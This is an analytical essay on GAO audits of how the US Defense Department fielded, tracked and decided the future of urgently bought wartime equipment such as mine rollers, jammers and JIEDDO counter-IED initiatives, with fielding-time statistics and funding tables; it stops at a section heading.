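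Troops already had mine rollers, which trucks pushed ahead of them to set off mines. But GAO reported in March 2011 that the Army and the Marine Corps were pursuing separate rollers and that DOD had never tested the two against each other.

Feedback from each service's users would not have shown which roller was better. If Army crews had reported fewer injuries, their roller might have been more effective, or they might have driven on safer roads or met smaller bombs. Each service could have been satisfied with its own roller while DOD paid for the worse one, or for two that were equally good. A fair comparison would put both rollers on similar vehicles, run them over the same ground and the same types of explosive, and record how often each roller triggered the device and how much of the blast reached the cab.

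### Evidence that delay was a real problem

GAO still had good reason to study speed. The case studies contain strong evidence that troops waited a long time for equipment that already existed, for reasons that had little to do with making sure it worked.

Funding problems delayed the X-ray vans for vehicle checkpoints, even though the vans were available commercially and theater commanders ranked them as a high priority. Officials combined the 22 vans with 55 other inspection systems, paid for all 77 in three installments and put the vans in the last one. According to GAO, the Army took 293 days after Joint Staff approval to find the money for the combined request, then another four months to award a contract. For the satellite radio handsets, JRAC spent 131 days working out which service would pay.

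*Competition for Interrogation Arm Contracts Needs Improvement* (DoD Inspector General, 2011) describes a similar delay with the Interrogation Arm, a mechanical arm with a camera and a claw that lets soldiers inspect a suspected bomb from a distance. JIEDDO validated the need and provided money in August 2006, but the program office did not notify contracting officials until nearly five months later. An engineering official said he had waited until he was confident the prototype would pass its tests. This seems a better reason for delay than a dispute over money, although the contracting officials could have used the time to plan.

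A much larger failure concerned mine-resistant, ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles, which are armored to protect their occupants from blasts. According to portions of an Inspector General audit that POGO released, DOD knew about the threat from mines and IEDs before the 2003 insurgency in Iraq but did not develop requirements for such vehicles, fund them or acquire them. How many casualties the vehicles later prevented is a separate statistical question.

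### The 2012 schedule sample

For its 2012 report, GAO started with the 70 joint needs that the Joint Staff validated from April 2008 through December 2010. It selected all 14 with estimated costs above $100 million and a random 14 of the other 56. Half of the randomly selected needs were for countering IEDs. GAO then dropped three of the 28, one because DOD had terminated the need before assigning a sponsor and two because it could not reach officials who knew about them.

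The remaining 25 needs had led to 45 projects, or "initiatives", because several organizations sometimes worked on the same need. At least nine organizations worked on one need for wide-area surveillance. GAO analyzed initiatives rather than needs, so a need with many initiatives counted for more than a need with one. Expensive needs also made up a larger share of the sample than of the original 70. Although GAO had chosen some of the needs at random, it warned that the results apply only to the initiatives it analyzed.

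GAO had dates or estimates covering the period from validation to initial fielding for 30 of the 45 initiatives. Of these, 19 had delivered within the two-year limit, and officials predicted that 7 more would. The forecasts deserve some caution, because 19 of the 30 initiatives reported delays against their original schedules, and 12 of those were at least three months late.

The median time from validation to fielding was 13 months for the 21 initiatives that had delivered. This figure somewhat understates the typical time because slow projects are more likely to be unfinished when auditors collect data. For the nine that had not delivered, the estimated median was 19 months. For all 30, the median falls between 13 and 18 months. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 428-day median from the 2010 cases, because that count began earlier, at theater endorsement.

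Equipment that already existed took slightly longer to arrive than equipment that needed development. The following medians are for the 21 delivered initiatives.

| Type of solution | Initiatives | Months from validation to contract | Months from validation to initial fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf product | 8 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Modified off-the-shelf product | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| New technology | 4 | 2 | 11 |

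Off-the-shelf products arrived a median of four months after there was a contract. The delay came earlier, while officials chose a product, found money and negotiated. In an extreme case, the organization responsible for night and all-weather sniper equipment waited 20 months for funding. All 13 initiatives in the other two categories built on work already under way, so the results do not show that inventing something is faster than buying it, especially since three of the four new-technology initiatives answered the same surveillance need.

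The median time from validation to funding fell from 8 months for needs validated in 2008 to 3 months for 2009 and 1 month for 2010. DOD officials credited a senior group, set up in November 2009, that met every three weeks to oversee urgent needs. Fielding times improved less steadily, with medians of 22 months for 2008, 12 for 2009 and 17 for 2010, counting estimates for unfinished initiatives.

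### Central Command's view of the work

Officials at US Central Command headquarters told GAO that they did not always know what organizations were developing in response to joint needs or how the work was progressing. This was a problem because the command had to plan operations around equipment that might not arrive.

GAO had similar difficulty. The Joint Staff, JRAC and JIEDDO compiled a list of initiatives for the auditors, but officials later found others missing from it, including some for wide-area surveillance. After receiving their assignments, organizations had estimated delivery dates for 25 of the 45 initiatives, often recording them only in briefing slides or e-mails. Calculating an overall success rate for joint needs would require a complete list of projects, and DOD apparently could not produce one even for 25 needs.

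Working with Central Command to refine requirements may have sped up fielding. Among delivered initiatives, the median time to fielding was 7.5 months when officials did this and 16 months when they did not. The groups contained only 10 and 11 initiatives and may have differed in other ways, but an early conversation could plausibly keep an organization from spending months on the wrong product.

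### Fast delivery and useful equipment

The 2012 report contains no measure of how well any of the delivered equipment performed in use. GAO tracked time only up to initial fielding, when the first units received the equipment. Initial fielding did not have to involve equipment. One initiative adapted a Naval Postgraduate School curriculum into a one-year master's degree for specialists in detecting homemade explosives, and its estimated completion date was when the first students would finish.

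By this standard, Angel Fire would have been a success because it arrived within a year, and the Razorback would have done even better. Neither system was in the 2012 sample, but GAO's method would not have distinguished them from equipment that troops relied on every day. The sample included a need for mine rollers in Afghanistan, but it does not show whose roller worked better.

The report does contain some evidence about performance before delivery. JIEDDO tested two handheld detectors for buried bombs containing little or no metal, and both initially failed to meet requirements. The Army Research Laboratory fixed the problems with one, called Minehound, but could not fix the other's as quickly. The testing caused a delay and probably kept an inadequate detector away from troops. In another case, testers asked for three to four months, but the schedule allowed only eight weeks. Shortening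 a test to deliver equipment sooner is sometimes reasonable, but it leaves more to find out in the field.

Unit rotations were one reason it was difficult to find out in the field whether equipment worked. Officials for 15 of the 45 initiatives said rotations had caused problems with fielding, and equipment sometimes reached a different unit from the one that had requested it. The new unit could report whether the equipment was useful but might not know exactly what problem the previous unit had wanted to solve. For 31 initiatives, the organization had or planned to have a representative in the theater to help units with new equipment. These representatives were well placed to hear complaints, but GAO describes their role as assistance and does not say whether they assessed performance.

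The Auditor General of Canada (2009) directly assessed whether vehicles that Canada had bought urgently worked. The auditors concluded that the RG-31 patrol vehicle and a new armored heavy truck were meeting operational needs, but that a tank replacement project had not met all of the most urgent needs. They could reach a separate conclusion about each project because there were only a few large ones. This would have been much harder for the hundreds of joint and Marine Corps requests in the American system, but GAO could have attempted it for its 25 joint needs.

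Auditors who start with a complete list of projects can also measure how often an assessment is missing. In 2008, when JIEDDO was spending more than $4 billion a year, a House Armed Services subcommittee examined the organization's own measures of success and found it "impossible to demonstrate which of the specific initiatives" were effective, according to *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008). Eight years later, the Inspector General examined a portfolio of 95 counter-IED initiatives worth $1.6 billion. JIEDDO's successor had failed to determine whether more than $100 million of equipment, at least 6 percent of the portfolio by value, worked, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016). That figure measures missing assessments, not bad equipment, and it comes from a later period, so it cannot fill the gap in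 GAO's earlier work.

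## Surveys of the responsible offices: who was supposed to judge results

The 2010 case studies contain few judgments of whether equipment was useful. For its March 2011 report, GAO asked the offices that handled urgent needs what they did, including whether they tracked equipment after delivery. Most said they had some role in tracking it, but most also said they did not collect all the data needed to determine how well it performed.

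### How GAO questioned the offices

The auditors used a questionnaire with 46 questions, which they called a data-collection instrument. It covered each office's mission, structure and origins, and its part in reviewing, funding, tracking and transitioning urgent needs. They first tested it on two offices, then adjusted the questions and layout.

The auditors took their starting list of offices from the Defense Science Board's *Fulfillment of Urgent Operational Needs* (2009), a study by a panel that advises the Pentagon. They showed the list to each office, asked whether it knew of any others, and contacted those it named, a method called snowball sampling. They then removed organizations that, in their judgment, did not fit their definition.

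Snowball sampling can find offices that no central list contains, but it misses any office that none of the respondents knows about. This is a weakness in a department whose officials complained that they could not see each other's work. GAO therefore reported "at least 31" entities. Four of the 31 entries each represent one service's program offices, which the auditors did not count, so the true number of offices was certainly higher than 31, perhaps much higher.

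The answers were also self-reported. The auditors interviewed officials and read policies, but their description of their methods does not mention checking the files of offices that said they tracked equipment. Because an office has some reason to overstate its role and little reason to say falsely that it lacks data, the admissions of missing data are stronger evidence than the claims of tracking. GAO did not publish the questionnaire or say exactly how many offices made up the "majority" that lacked data.

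The 31 entities worked within eight processes. The Joint Staff, the four services, JIEDDO, Special Operations Command and the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which supplies units with commercial and existing products, each had one. An Army unit could apply to the Rapid Equipping Force or use the older Operational Needs Statement process. The entities also overlapped by subject. Eight had a role in surveillance and intelligence equipment, six in communications and computers, and five in countering IEDs.

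### What the $76.9 billion covers

GAO also used the questionnaire to ask how much money each office had received for urgent needs. Its total for fiscal years 2005 through 2010 breaks down as follows.

| Recipient | Billions of 2010 dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) vehicle task force | 40.4 | 53% |
| JIEDDO | 19.5 | 25% |
| Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Task Force | 6.3 | 8% |
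| Ten smaller recipients | 10.8 | 14% |
| Total | 76.9 | 100% |

After the March 2011 hearing, the House Armed Services Committee asked Dee, the JRAC director, for the total cost of what DOD had fielded. He replied in writing that the department did not have the figure and could not readily obtain it, and he cited two estimates instead, one from the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, and one from GAO.

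In a second study in September 2009, the board estimated the total at more than $50 billion for 2005 to 2009. About 80 percent of that went to JIEDDO and the armored vehicles, close to their 78 percent share of GAO's total. GAO said the two totals differed in size because its own included fiscal year 2010 and was in 2010 dollars.

The total leaves out some spending, because none of the 13 recipients in the published breakdown belongs to the Marine Corps or Special Operations Command. It measures money made available to the offices, which covered processing requests and developing equipment as well as some purchases, so it is not the price of the equipment that troops received.

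Most of the money went to armored vehicles and JIEDDO's projects, so evaluating them could have shown DOD what most of it achieved. That would have left out many smaller items, some of which may have mattered just as much to the units that asked for them.

### Who tracked equipment and who decided its future

A GAO table shows which offices had a role in each of its six activities. The table has 30 rows for the 31 entities because it merges the Rapid Fielding Directorate, a Pentagon office for speeding up new equipment, with two offices under it. The totals below are counts of the table's check marks.

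| Activity | What it involves | Rows with a role, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Confirming that the need is urgent and genuine | 10 |
| Facilitation | Working out requirements, costs and possible solutions | 22 |
| Sourcing | Approving a plan and assigning a sponsor | 18 |
| Execution | Developing and fielding the equipment | 9 |
| Tracking | Collecting users' feedback and performance data | 20 |
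| Transition, transfer or terminate | Deciding the equipment's future | 9 |

The count for validation leaves out a Marine Corps office that validated needs only after officials had chosen a solution and a sponsor.

Seven rows show a role in both tracking equipment and making the final decision about it. Thirteen, including those for JRAC and the Joint Staff, show only a tracking role. Two offices helped decide what happened to equipment but claimed no role in tracking it. One was the Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Task Force, which received the third-largest amount of money. The remaining eight rows show neither role.

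It can make sense for one office to collect evidence and another to make the decision, as long as the evidence reaches the second office. In DOD it often did not, because offices supplied incomplete information to the tracking databases. According to GAO, most of the 20 offices with a tracking role followed only the requests they had processed or the equipment they had developed, so some items may have had several offices following them and others none.

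One office told GAO that its information on whether equipment succeeded was "largely anecdotal" and that nobody collected or reported it uniformly. The Air Force tracked equipment in a database during development but had no formal measures for assessing its performance after deployment or reporting that performance to senior leaders.

Some of the offices that claimed to track equipment must have had incomplete data. If the 30 rows correspond to the offices that answered the question about data, the majority with incomplete data included at least 16 offices, so at most 14 collected everything they needed. Since 20 rows show a tracking role, at least 6 of those offices lacked some of the data, and all 20 may have.

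The phrase "all the data needed" is also broad, so an office that knew its equipment worked but had no repair costs could give the same answer as one that had heard nothing since delivery. The survey is good evidence that incomplete information was common, but it does not show how serious the gaps were.

GAO also faulted DOD for having no universal set of performance measures, which JRAC officials said they were trying to develop. No single technical measure would probably suit both a satellite telephone and a mine roller, but DOD could have asked every unit the same few questions, such as whether it used the equipment, whether the equipment met the need, and whether the unit would ask for it again. The answers would at least have shown officials which items deserved a closer look.

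### Assessments by military testers

Dee told the House Armed Services Committee that Army and Marine Corps testers surveyed users in the theater. The Army Test and Evaluation Command had written about 166 reports on urgently fielded equipment in roughly 18 months. Dee said these reports could lead a command to change its request, withdraw it, or start again because the first solution "just plain didn't work".

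A total of 166 reports is substantial. A rough estimate based on Army officials' figures is that only about 200 Army statements sought something new over three and a half years. The comparison is loose because the periods differ, several reports can cover one item, and the testers may also have assessed joint equipment. Even so, the total is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Army seldom checked anything.

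Neither the Army Test and Evaluation Command nor its Marine Corps counterpart appears among the 31 entities, so the survey may have missed two of the organizations that knew most about performance. Some offices may also have reported collecting no performance data because testers collected it for them.

Dee said, however, that the reports were available on the websites of different parts of the department but "not necessarily rolled up into a single spot". He added in his written answers that nobody had analyzed how urgent equipment performed at the department level. GAO's William Solis similarly said at the same House Armed Services Committee hearing that DOD could perhaps judge JIEDDO's projects one at a time but still did not know how effective they were overall.

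An official deciding about one piece of equipment could therefore be well informed if testers had examined it and the official knew where to look. But someone in charge of the whole effort could not tell from these reports how often urgent purchases succeeded or which kinds tended to fail.

### What the written policies required

GAO also compared the written policies of seven organizations. Three covered every activity, and the other four left out tracking, the final decision or both.

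| Organization | Policy covers tracking | Policy covers the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff | No | No |
| Navy | No | No |
| Special Operations Command | No | Yes |
| Air Force | Yes | No |
| Army | Yes | Yes |
| Marine Corps | Yes | Yes |
| JIEDDO | Yes | Yes |

The policies did not reliably reflect what offices said they did. Offices in the Joint Staff, the Navy and Special Operations Command reported a role in tracking, although their policies did not mention one. Two groups of Navy offices also reported a role in the final decision, which Navy policy did not define for them. The Air Force's policy covered tracking, but the service had no formal measures of performance after deployment.

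A written rule still matters because an informal practice can end when the staff who follow it leave. The Navy had named the Chief of Naval Operations, its senior officer, as the "gatekeeper" for urgent needs, but its guidance did not make the gatekeeper responsible for ensuring that anyone tracked those needs or for overseeing the final decision.

The gap in the Joint Staff's policy was probably the most harmful. A service has an obvious interest in whether the equipment it buys for its own troops works, but a joint need crosses service boundaries, so it can easily happen that no organization judges the result unless a rule assigns that duty. The Joint Staff's 2005 instruction also did not cover execution or explaining rejections. Officials at one combatant command complained that they never learned why the Joint Staff had turned down their requests.

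The table may make some policies look better than they were. GAO described the tracking missing from three policies as following a requirement while a solution was still in development, not as getting feedback from users. A policy that required officials to monitor progress toward delivery, but not to find out whether the equipment worked, could perhaps have earned a "yes".

### The failed attempt to require feedback in 2007

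The Joint Staff had already tried to fill the gap in its own policy. In 2007 it drafted a revision of the 2005 instruction that would have created a process for feedback on joint equipment. It canceled the draft after failing to win approval across the department, partly because the combatant commands and the services disagreed about who should provide the feedback.

According to officials' accounts reported by GAO, the commands said that their resources were committed to planning and managing operations, and that feedback was the services' responsibility under Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. The services replied that these were joint needs, so the user, which they considered to be the combatant command, should provide the feedback.

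The commands' legal argument has some force. Title 10 makes the services responsible for equipping their own forces, and that duty could reasonably include checking that the equipment works. But the services' duty would not stop a command from reporting what it knew. DOD officials later told GAO that Title 10 would not prevent the department from consolidating or streamlining how it processed urgent needs. That is a separate question, but it suggests that the law left DOD considerable freedom to divide up the work.

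The argument about workload depends on how much work the Joint Staff was asking for. The 283 joint requests in the database arrived at an average of about four a month, and some never led to a delivery, so a short assessment of each fielded item would have meant fewer than four a month. A wartime headquarters could probably have managed that. A proper field evaluation of each item would have taken much more work, but by 2011 the services had testers in the theater who could do most of it.

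The services were right that their own assessments could not show whether equipment had met a joint need, since the Army's results focused on Army matters. They were less convincing in treating the command as the user, because the people who drove the vehicles and carried the radios were mostly soldiers and Marines, whom the services had trained and equipped. The services also had the engineers and testers.

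Letting either the service or the command judge results alone would also have been unwise, because each had a possible conflict of interest. A service that pays for joint equipment may want to stop supporting it, and GAO warned that a joint view of performance was especially important in such cases. A command that does not pay loses little by asking to keep anything that might be useful.

Dividing the work could have reconciled the two positions. The services could have collected performance data and users' opinions, while the command stated whether the equipment had met the command's need and whether that need still existed. Someone above both would have had to impose this division, because each had a reason to prefer that the other do the work.

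The Joint Staff tried again in 2008, and its new draft was still circulating in the department when GAO reported in April 2010. In 2009 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered a pilot office in Afghanistan to help units prepare their requests. The office had not started work by the time of the report, and it was unclear whether it would collect feedback. The joint process still had no formal method for telling joint officials how well equipment had performed, nearly five years after it began.

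GAO recommended a formal feedback channel in which the services would do the reporting, although the same report argued that feedback from commanders in the field would help officials decide what to keep. Under the rules that DOD began issuing in 2012, whoever had stated the requirement took on more of the duty.

### Whether to merge the offices

The Defense Science Board thought missing rules were only part of the problem. According to GAO, the board's 2009 studies found that DOD had done little to build a permanent capability for handling urgent needs. The board counted more than 20 rapid-reaction programs and organizations. In July 2009 it recommended separating "rapid" from "deliberate" acquisition and creating a Rapid Acquisition and Fielding Agency to run the rapid side. The new agency would concentrate on joint needs, help the commands anticipate future needs, and coordinate with the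 services to track all urgent requests.

The Department of the Navy's *Comments on the Defense Science Board report* (August 2009) endorsed the report's "spirit and intent". Other officials had doubts about a new agency, which would have been a permanent way around DOD's existing institutions. Some of them pointed out to GAO that Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, had publicly questioned why DOD had to bypass those institutions to protect troops.

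Dee made a related objection before the House Armed Services Committee, saying that giving the job to one agency would almost relieve the rest of the department of worrying about immediate threats. DOD preferred to keep the existing organizations and put a senior group above them to set priorities. The objection is reasonable with regard to speed, since urgent projects depend on budget officials, contracting officers and transport staff all over the department. It is less relevant to evaluation, because a central office could analyze everyone's performance reports without taking over equipment purchases.

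In its 2011 report, GAO did not recommend any particular merger. It asked DOD to study the possibilities and offered four examples:

- one Pentagon-level office could take over all eight processes, including tracking, while the services' program offices continued to develop the equipment
- offices with overlapping missions could merge, such as those working on biometrics, the identification of people by fingerprints and similar traits
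- each service could appoint a gatekeeper to oversee a request from validation to the final decision
- each service could combine its own duplicate steps.

The first option would have done the most to bring evidence together. A gatekeeper in each service would have clarified who was responsible, but DOD would still have had several processes to coordinate. GAO acknowledged that an extra layer of oversight might slow the response to urgent requests, and that merging offices might stifle innovation or lose expertise. It did not estimate how much money any option would save.

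According to GAO, a later review by DOD's Deputy Chief Management Officer concluded that the overlap provided "legitimate depth" because several organizations could develop different solutions to a complex problem. The review also found that DOD should document its processes better and make them more visible across the department.

The argument for depth is sound in principle. Suppose two offices work independently on a device, and each has a 60 percent chance of producing one that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 84 percent. But troops get the full benefit only if DOD finds out which device works and buys that one for everybody. If each service buys its own, a given unit has only a 60 percent chance of receiving a device that works.

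Two projects in the 2011 report show how a second effort can both help and hurt. The Navy developed a directed-energy device for troops in the theater, and JIEDDO later paid the Air Force to develop a more powerful, faster-moving version. The Air Force decided its version would not meet requirements and deferred fielding it, but the Navy still planned to begin fielding its own in 2011. With two projects, one could continue when the other ran into trouble. However, DOD officials told GAO that safety concerns specific to the Air Force's version might make troops less willing to accept the technology.

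Offices could also cooperate without merging. JRAC, Central Command, JIEDDO and the Army combined eight related joint requests for surveillance and base protection into one system, which an Army program office fielded about six months after funding.

The mine rollers are a much weaker case for in-depth evaluation. The Marine Corps version cost about $85,000 and the Army's between $77,000 and $225,000. DOD had not tested them against each other, and officials disagreed about which was more effective. Even a clear test result might not have ended the duplication, because JIEDDO, which helped pay for both, told GAO that it could not force the services to buy one roller over the other.

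## Reviews of what became of the equipment: adoption, temporary funding or termination

JIEDDO could not force the services to choose one mine roller or to take over equipment it had paid for. GAO reviewed JIEDDO repeatedly from 2007 to 2012 and found that the services used temporary war funding to sustain most of the equipment they took over, and that they postponed or refused some takeovers. The reviews include several counts of what happened to the equipment, but these are too incomplete to show how much urgently bought equipment DOD kept.

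### What each outcome requires

The choice between transition, transfer and termination depends on how long DOD will need the capability. Under GAO's 2011 definitions, transition is for an enduring need, transfer is for a temporary need that will last for some time, and termination is for niche equipment that current operations do not require.

A transition requires the most from a service. The service has to include the equipment in its base budget, the regular budget that continues in peacetime, and pay for its upkeep every year. It also needs mechanics to repair the equipment, instructors to train new operators, spare parts, and an office responsible for all of this.

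Urgently bought equipment often arrives without this support. JIEDDO relied on contractors called field service representatives to support counter-IED systems, but it did not track them in its personnel system, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2008). Hiring contractors is a sensible way to start quickly when no soldier knows the equipment. However, a service that takes over the equipment must either keep paying them or train its own people, and it cannot easily estimate the cost if nobody has counted the contractors.

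JIEDDO gave the Army's combat training centers training aids, including stand-ins for mine-resistant vehicles, without first planning their upkeep with the directorate in charge of the centers. The directorate then faced a $12.7 million bill that it had not budgeted for. Army officials told GAO that they could not quickly move money from other programs to cover it.

Transferred equipment needs mechanics and parts, which the military pays for with appropriations for overseas contingency operations, the money Congress provides for current wars. Terminating equipment also takes some work, such as shipping the Angel Fire aircraft back to the United States.

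### Why the budget cycle favored war funding

JIEDDO planned to pay for an initiative's upkeep for two fiscal years and then either dispose of the initiative or transfer it to a military service. A DOD directive required JIEDDO to plan for moving initiatives into programs of record. But in October 2009 service officials told GAO that JIEDDO's schedule might not give them enough time to request and receive money through the base budget, which takes nearly two years from planning to the start of spending.

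In a hypothetical case, units receive a device in October 2008, at the start of fiscal year 2009. JIEDDO pays for its upkeep in fiscal years 2009 and 2010, so a service needs its own money by October 2010. To get that money from the base budget, the service must start planning around the end of 2008, when soldiers have had the device for only a few weeks. If the service waits a year to see how well the device works, the money will arrive about a year late.

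War funding can cover the missing year, which is reasonable because it keeps the device in service while officials find out whether it is worth keeping. But soldiers receive the same spare parts whichever budget pays for them, so the equipment can seem secure when nobody has arranged to keep it. War funding also lets the service put off choosing between the device and its own long-term programs. As GAO warned, Congress does not necessarily renew war appropriations each year. When they end, the device must compete with programs already in the base budget, and the service may have no time left to plan for it.

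GAO had raised this problem with DOD in a November 2008 report and recommended a better process for including upkeep costs in the budget cycle. JIEDDO said it would work with the department to develop one, but service officials told GAO in its next review that the process had not improved.

### Three rules for making the decision

The Joint Staff, Navy and Air Force had no written rules on who should make the final decision. GAO compared the rules of three organizations that did have a policy.

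| Organization | Rule in 2011 | Equipment covered |
|---|---|---|
| JIEDDO | Decide within 2 years whether to transition, transfer or terminate | Initiatives that JIEDDO funded |
| Special Operations Command | Check after 1 year whether the theater still needs the equipment and, if so, define future costs and how to fund them | The command's own urgent needs |
| Army | Review nominated equipment and approve some of it for continued support | Nominated equipment only |

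JIEDDO's deadline was clear, but the services did not have to accept its decision. If a service deferred or rejected an initiative, JIEDDO could keep paying for it indefinitely, offer it again in a later year or end it. Continuing to pay for old initiatives left less money for new ones. JIEDDO ran a working group to notify the services of upcoming transitions. It also briefed a Joint Staff board every quarter and a senior budget group every year on initiatives worth more than $25 million. Lack of warning therefore probably does not explain most of the refusals.

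Special Operations Command was in an easier position because its commander has had the authority since 1987 to develop, buy and fund equipment specific to special operations. The command could therefore decide that it still needed an item and fund it without persuading another service to pay. Its review also came early enough to leave some time for budgeting.

The main weakness of the Army's process, Capabilities Development for Rapid Transition, was that somebody had to nominate the equipment. GAO noted that the process did not track everything the Army had fielded for urgent needs, so useful equipment with no advocate could be left out, especially as the Army lacked a full inventory of its tactical nonstandard equipment. Nomination also makes it hard to judge the whole effort by the results. If units mostly nominate equipment they like, a high approval rate is little evidence about the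 equipment nobody nominated. GAO's 2011 report does not give the number of systems the Army reviewed, kept or terminated.

As GAO describes these rules, none of them based the decision on evidence that the equipment worked. Asking whether troops still need a piece of equipment is useful, but it doesn't show whether the equipment works, since troops may badly need a bomb detector and have one that performs poorly.

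### How many initiatives the services took over

For fiscal year 2010, JIEDDO recommended that the services take over 22 initiatives, 19 as transfers paid for with war funding and only 3 as transitions into their base budgets. The transfers were worth $233 million and the transitions $4.5 million, so about 98 percent of the money would have come from war funding. Two of the transitions were for bomb-sniffing dogs, in the Army and the Air Force, and the third was for the Navy to detect homemade explosives. By late May 2009, further transfers had raised JIEDDO's estimate of what the services would have to pay for transferred initiatives to $410 million.

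For fiscal year 2011, GAO found that the Army and Navy had deferred or rejected 16 initiatives that JIEDDO wanted them to take. Together they were worth at least $16 million, not counting the training initiatives. The Army later rejected nine of the 16, all of them training or medical initiatives. GAO did not report how many initiatives JIEDDO had offered that year, so the figures do not give a refusal rate.

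DOD objected that GAO had concentrated on a few difficult cases. In October 2009 JIEDDO's director, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, wrote that 142 initiatives through fiscal year 2011 "have or will successfully transfer, transition, or terminate". That total combines all three outcomes and must include forecasts, because fiscal year 2011 was still a year away. Even if the 22 initiatives from fiscal year 2010 are among the 142 and the services accepted every one, the share the services took over could be anywhere from 15 to 100 percent.

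The main counts from GAO's reviews of JIEDDO are as follows.

| Period | Count | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 301 approved initiatives | What became of them |
| Fiscal year 2010 | 19 recommended transfers and 3 recommended transitions | Whether the services accepted them all |
| Fiscal year 2011 | 16 deferrals or rejections by the Army and Navy | How many initiatives JIEDDO had offered |
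| Through fiscal year 2011 | 142 transfers, transitions and terminations | The number for each outcome |
| June 2011 | 223 active initiatives | How many others had ended |

JIEDDO could not easily fill these gaps from its own records. Its system for tracking funds contained 887 identification numbers, which covered overhead as well as counter-IED initiatives. In May 2011 staff began going through the numbers one by one, and by mid-June they had identified the 223 active initiatives. The other 664 were an unsorted mix of overhead and initiatives that were no longer active. Officials told GAO they could produce a complete list in two to four days, but they had not done so by mid-December.

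Details of inactive initiatives were even harder to recover. For *Counter-Improvised Explosive Devices* (2012), GAO surveyed organizations across DOD and identified 1,340 potential initiatives since fiscal year 2008. JIEDDO did not return surveys for 481, or 81 percent, of its own initiatives. Its officials said that the staff who knew the inactive initiatives had left and that searching the files by hand would take too long. DOD objected that it had given GAO access to the records. GAO replied that only a knowledgeable JIEDDO program manager could have extracted reliable information from them.

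This gap would bias any study that relied on JIEDDO's list of active initiatives. Failed projects are more likely than successful ones to have ended, so the remaining projects would make JIEDDO's record look better than it was. The list would also omit projects that worked well but that no service would fund.

### A jammer that the command wanted and the services did not

A service and a combatant command can disagree about whether to keep equipment, as happened with a portable jammer. In 2006 US Central Command asked for a jammer that troops could carry to block the radio signals that set off bombs. JIEDDO paid for a first model and delivered it in 2007. Army officials told GAO that troops in Iraq made little use of it because it was too heavy to carry on top of their body armor.

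The joint board in charge of jammers then planned to field a newer model, CREW 3.1. JIEDDO said a technical board had tried to balance the services' different requirements in the design. Central Command confirmed in September 2009 that it still needed the jammer, but Army and Marine Corps officials said they had no formal requirement for it. DOD planned to field it to all the services anyway. When GAO published its report that October, DOD had not identified who would pay for full procurement or upkeep.

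Both positions are understandable. The command would not have to pay for the upkeep, whereas a service plans for its whole force over many years and has to take the money for a portable jammer from something else it wants.

Evidence from the field could have narrowed the disagreement. The Army had reported little use of the first model, which was a good argument against that model but did not show whether troops would carry its replacement. A trial with a few units could have recorded how often troops took the new jammer on patrol, what they left behind to make room for it, and whether it blocked the signals they encountered.

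The Army was also unhappy with a vehicle-mounted jammer that JIEDDO had funded, although the Army was its main user. After DOD awarded the contract, at least 20 design changes were proposed, including two to make the jammer work properly in high temperatures and one to stop it from interfering with vehicles' satellite navigation. Army officials said they might have brought it into use sooner with a more direct role on the Navy-led board that managed the changes. In the meantime, the Army kept its own system, Duke, as its principal jammer.

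By February 2012 the Army was developing new technology for Duke at an expected cost of about $1.06 billion, even though DOD had designated a Navy system as the ground-based jammer for the whole department. The Army wanted Duke to disrupt enemy communications as well as bombs. Navy officials told GAO that their system could be expanded to do the same and was further along in development. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had not settled the matter.

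Duke had the backing of a large service with its own money and reasons to continue it. That backing helps to explain why Duke survived, but does not show whether it was the better jammer. A command wanted the portable jammer, but no service had agreed to pay for it, and its future was much less certain.

### A tool that JIEDDO dropped and another agency kept

In 2009, JIEDDO acquired a tool called Tripwire Analytical Capability for searching intelligence data, and then developed it further. JIEDDO also considered using it to collect information on counter-IED initiatives elsewhere in DOD, which might have helped with the missing inventory. It abandoned that idea in May 2011 after deciding that cheaper commercial products were available.

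On July 1, 2011, JIEDDO stopped funding the tool because it had a limited purpose, cost a lot and overlapped with other tools. JIEDDO had paid for about 70 tools for collecting and analyzing data, and its officials acknowledged that they overlapped to some degree. However, GAO found that JIEDDO had not compared all the options for combining or streamlining them, so it could not be certain that it had chosen the best one.

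When GAO reported in February 2012, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was still developing the tool for its own use. The tool would count as a termination in JIEDDO's records, but it was still an active DOD project under a new owner. GAO was concerned about duplication, although DIA may have had a use for the tool that JIEDDO did not. An accurate count of outcomes would have to include what happens to systems that other organizations take over after the original sponsor stops paying for them.

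### Deciding without evidence of effect

In April 2010 GAO linked DOD's difficulty in deciding which equipment to keep long term to its poor guidance, which included no formal channel for feedback on joint needs. Without assessments, the decision can depend too heavily on whether a system has a sponsor.

Suppose DOD has fielded 100 systems, of which 60 work well and 40 do not, and it keeps every system that has a willing sponsor. If sponsors support half of each group, DOD keeps 30 good systems and 20 bad ones. The share that works well is still 60 percent, which is what DOD could expect from choosing at random.

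Sponsors usually know something about what they support, so the real result was probably better than that. If they support 70 percent of 60 good systems and 35 percent of 40 bad ones, DOD keeps 42 good systems and 14 bad ones, and the share that works rises from 60 to 75 percent. But DOD also loses 18 systems that work. With reliable assessments, officials could look for sponsors for those 18 and question the continued funding of the 14 bad ones.

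Effective equipment did not always receive funding for further development. The Defense Intelligence Agency deployed a chemical sensor in 2009 that proved effective at detecting IEDs, although the agency had not designed it for that purpose. JIEDDO declined the agency's request to fund further development, and in 2010 it began developing its own sensor with similar technology. DOD argued that the two systems were for distinctly different threats and targets, which would justify having both. GAO still considered them overlapping because their technology and capabilities were similar.

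In April 2010, JIEDDO began planning its evaluations earlier, while initiatives were still in the early stages of development. By February 2012, it had plans for 24 of the 32 initiatives it had started since April 2010. The plans specified which tests to run and which data to collect. This was an improvement, since a service that has to budget two years ahead needs results early. However, GAO did not report how many of the 24 evaluations had influenced a decision to keep or end an initiative.

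### Justified terminations and bad transitions

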